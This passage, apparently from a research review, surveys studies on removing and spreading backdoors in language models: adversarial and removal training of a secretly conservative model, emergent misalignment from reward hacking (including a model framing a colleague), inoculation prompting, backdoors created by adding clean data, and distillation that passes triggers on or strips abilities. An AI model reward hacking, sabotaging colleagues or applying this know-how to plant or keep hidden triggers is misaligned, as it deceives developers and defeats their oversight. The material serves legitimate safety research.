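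Some of the improvement may have come from the model misidentifying its users' politics. After training on the gun owners, it often described clearly conservative users as liberal. But it also gave liberal answers to users it still described as conservative, so misidentification can't explain all of the improvement. The group also considers its measure of the model's beliefs fragile. The distinction would matter in a real schemer, because a model that had only stopped recognizing opportunities to misbehave could do so again if something convinced it that an opportunity was real.

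#### The same model without adversarial examples

The group also trained the model without the trigger, using 2,400 clearly liberal users paired with liberal answers. The model already gave such users liberal answers almost every time. The group repeated some of these runs on a mirror-image model that was secretly liberal.

| Learning rate | Secret view | Drop in triggered answers (percentage points) |
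|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Conservative | 88.5 in one run, 57.7 in another |
| 0.00001 | Liberal | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | Conservative | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | Liberal | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | Conservative | 5.0 |

Removal depended on the learning rate, as it did in the Llama sleeper agents, but here it did little harm to the model's abilities. Installing the behavior had lowered the model's MMLU score from 57.4% to 53.6%, and removal training raised it slightly, to 54.8%, in the run with the 57.7-point drop. In the run with the 88.5-point drop, much of the change came during a sudden jump in the training loss around step 60, so a high learning rate may work partly by knocking the model out of its previous solution.

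The task probably made removal easy. Every answer in the removal data was liberal, so a model could fit all of it by always giving the liberal answer, whoever the user was. The adversarial runs allowed the same shortcut, and in those the model also became less liberal with liberal users, which suggests that it had partly stopped taking the user into account. Pirate training allows a similar shortcut, since the model can talk like a pirate everywhere. A developer who trains on varied, sensible answers to varied requests gives the model no such simple rule to learn.

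There is also evidence that good behavior in software agents generalizes less readily. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both did about equally well on the training tasks, but safe behavior was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. What counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so correcting an agent on a sample of tasks may not correct it on the rest.

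### Conditional misbehavior that nobody planted

The triggered behaviors described so far were trained in deliberately, but some training produces conditional misbehavior by accident. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task was graded) went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team then trained one such model on human feedback and found that it still misbehaved in some contexts.

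In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the first part of this work with openly available models. Most of their models learned to hack, but broader misbehavior followed inconsistently and depended heavily on the test. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions, but misbehaved 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague. Some of the misbehavior may not come from hacking, because a comparison model trained without the chance to hack also drifted slightly in that direction.

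Dubiński and colleagues tested whether later training on good behavior removes an accidental policy of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained security flaws. This training is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions too. They then trained the model on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost vanished. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a cue that resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times higher.

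That higher rate was still only 0.41%, so the later training had removed most of the behavior. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start was far less effective. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3% with the Python cue and below 0.4% without it. Rehearsal would explain the difference. Training on a mixture keeps reinforcing both the bad behavior on insecure code and the good behavior in conversations, so the model does best by learning to tell the two contexts apart. When the conversations come last, nothing reinforces the bad behavior. Rehearsal would also explain why replay preserved Qwen3-32B's new behavior when mixed in but undid it when added afterward.

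#### Asking for the behavior during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this problem instead of repairing it. Developers who suspect that their training data contains bad behavior add an instruction to behave that way, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. They hope the model will tie the behavior to the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced misbehavior in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments.

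The method can also work against backdoors. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones whose requests didn't, adding a prompt that described an assistant that is malicious only when an unusual token appears. The trigger had little effect on the finished model. The prompt didn't mention the trigger itself, so a developer could use it without knowing which examples an attacker had planted.

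But the instruction can become a trigger for the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, which made the model claim to be Hitler about 31% of the time when a request had a particular format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this rate to almost zero in nine of ten runs. When the instruction was also present at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Some very different instructions also brought the persona back, including an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

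Training a model on its own text reduced the problem in some cases. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on their own text also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

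### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Mixing in good data can hide a behavior behind a cue. It can also create a backdoor that the bad data alone would not have produced, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

They told Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and training another copy of the model on them had no visible effect on its language. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The resulting model answered ordinary questions in German 72% of the time when they mentioned Michael, and never when they didn't. A model can pick up traits from apparently meaningless text written by a model with the same starting weights, an effect known as subliminal learning. Training on only the first 5,000 lists for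 the same number of steps still produced no German, so extra training time doesn't explain the result.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that two cues always occur together in the original data, the number-list task and the name Michael. The model can attribute the German tendency to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The added lists show the same task without that tendency, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

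$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. The group uses $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and $L$ rises to 0.76.

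The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data should have no effect, since $q$ is then 0. When the group replaced the added lists with general instructions and answers, the German responses did disappear. But in a similar experiment on reward hacking, where the trigger was an inoculation prompt, general instructions had a small effect. Training only on the hacking examples gave 6.7% misaligned answers under that prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3%, while a mixture with 80% clean examples gave 15.7%. Under a normal prompt the rate stayed at about 4.5%. A developer who checked the hacking examples by training on them alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

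These backdoors may be fragile. The language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA. In most of the full-weight runs on the smaller model, the German backdoor appeared and then vanished as the same training continued. It never appeared when the group replaced the Adam-type optimizer with plain gradient descent.

For a developer trying to remove a backdoor, the danger is training data that requires different responses depending on whether the trigger is present. Ordinary adversarial training should avoid this because it uses sensible answers in both cases, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish them. The standard recipe for installing a sleeper agent trains the model to respond differently when the trigger is present.

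### Copying a suppressed model into a new network

All these methods leave the model with most of its old weights, where a suppressed behavior might survive. Distillation can avoid this by replacing the old network, the teacher, with a new one, the student. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use it in three steps:

1. They suppress the unwanted ability in the teacher, using any method that leaves its other abilities mostly intact.
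2. They create a student with the same design and random weights.
3. They run both networks on a large body of text and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token, using the KL divergence as the loss.

The student learns the abilities that affect the teacher's probabilities because it needs them to match those probabilities. An ability that the teacher has but doesn't use has little or no effect on the probabilities, so the student can match them without learning it.

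#### Identical outputs with different abilities

Lee and colleagues first showed that training a model to match the outputs of one that lacks a capability isn't enough to remove that capability if the model keeps its old weights. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They gave a network with random weights the same training.

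Next they taught all three Korean, trying ten learning rates and recording the fastest improvement at each point. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened in a 300-million-parameter model that had to lose multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. So a model can pass every test of its outputs and still fail the relearning test for erasure.

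An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's Korean output is $gk$, where $k$ is the strength of its Korean knowledge and $g$ is a gate that lets the knowledge reach the output. The bilingual network has $k = 2$ and $g = 1$, so its output is 2. Small gradient steps toward an output of 0 shrink both numbers but keep $k^2 - g^2$ equal to 3, so training ends with $g = 0$ and $k = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. This closes the gate but leaves most of the knowledge in place. A new network might start with $g = k = 0.01$. Its output is already almost 0, so training toward 0 hardly changes it. If both networks then train toward an output of 2, the bilingual one reaches 1.9 in about a quarter of the time the new one takes, because its large $k$ gives the gate a strong gradient from the start.

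#### Results with ordinary unlearning

A developer wouldn't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models that had been through ordinary unlearning. One method trained the bilingual model to assign equal probability to every token on Korean text. Within 100 steps, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to about 12.4 nats, close to random guessing, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. This model relearned Korean quickly, but a new network trained to copy it relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

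The result depends on how well the suppression worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher trained with even suppression had 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The teacher trained with RMU, which scrambles internal activations, had 62% and 6.8%. Copying the RMU model also slowed relearning, but less.

#### Damaging the old network instead of starting over

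Training a new network from scratch costs roughly as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher, a method they call UNDO:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. In the invented example, the leftover knowledge would fall from 1.73 to about 0.69. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping or has gone through the pretraining data once.

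More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, so developers could choose how much compute to use for added resistance. The amount of noise mattered much less than how far the weights shrank. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute as that retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

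The results were more mixed on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some competing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the mixed results to short training, since the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. More text might solve the problem, but they did not test this on a model of this size.

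### How a backdoor can survive copying

Lee and colleagues removed broad abilities from models that had no backdoors. If a teacher's backdoor still works, the student shouldn't learn it unless the trigger appears in the distillation text, in which case the student will learn the insult along with everything else. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't filter it out. A trigger planted in web text is the likelier problem, because developers often use web text for distillation.

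Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found that a backdoor can also spread when the full trigger is rare or absent. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. They then trained students on 3,000 ordinary questions. Some students imitated the teacher's written answers, and others matched its probabilities for each token, as in Lee and colleagues' method. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was three common words ("name," "difference" and "many") scattered through the request.

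| Student | Before distillation | After copying written answers | After matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |

The common words probably helped, because parts of the trigger turned up in the distillation questions. But matching probabilities also passed on some of the backdoor when the trigger was the invented word "BadMagic," with refusal rates of 11% to 41.5%. Small differences in probability could explain this. Suppose the backdoor raises the chance that the teacher begins its answer to an ordinary question with a refusal, from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 3,000 written answers, that would produce about three refusals instead of none. Training on those answers would teach the student very little about the backdoor, while matching probabilities would expose it to the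 difference on every question.

The larger student in each family picked up more of the backdoor, but most results come from a single run, and size may not be the reason. The teacher in each family was made from that same larger model, and shared starting weights make hidden traits easier to pick up. All the students began as pretrained models, and a student that starts with random weights might inherit less. UNDO's students keep part of the teacher's weights, so they could inherit more, at least at low $\alpha$.

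Copying written answers looks safer, because it passed on some of a teacher's knowledge without passing on a triggered behavior. Averaged over all four triggers the group tested, students trained this way refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% before distillation. When the teacher had studied graduate-level science questions, students that copied its answers to unrelated questions improved on the GPQA science test by 4.8 points on average, as much as students that matched its probabilities. The teachers had a large lead, so most of their knowledge didn't transfer, and some of the test questions had been in the teachers' training data.

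Distillation might also solve the problem with pirate training, where the insults returned once the model stopped talking like a pirate. A new network that copied the pirate-speaking model would learn pirate speech without ever having learned the insults, so training it to speak normally should not bring them back. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Mansurov and colleagues tried this.
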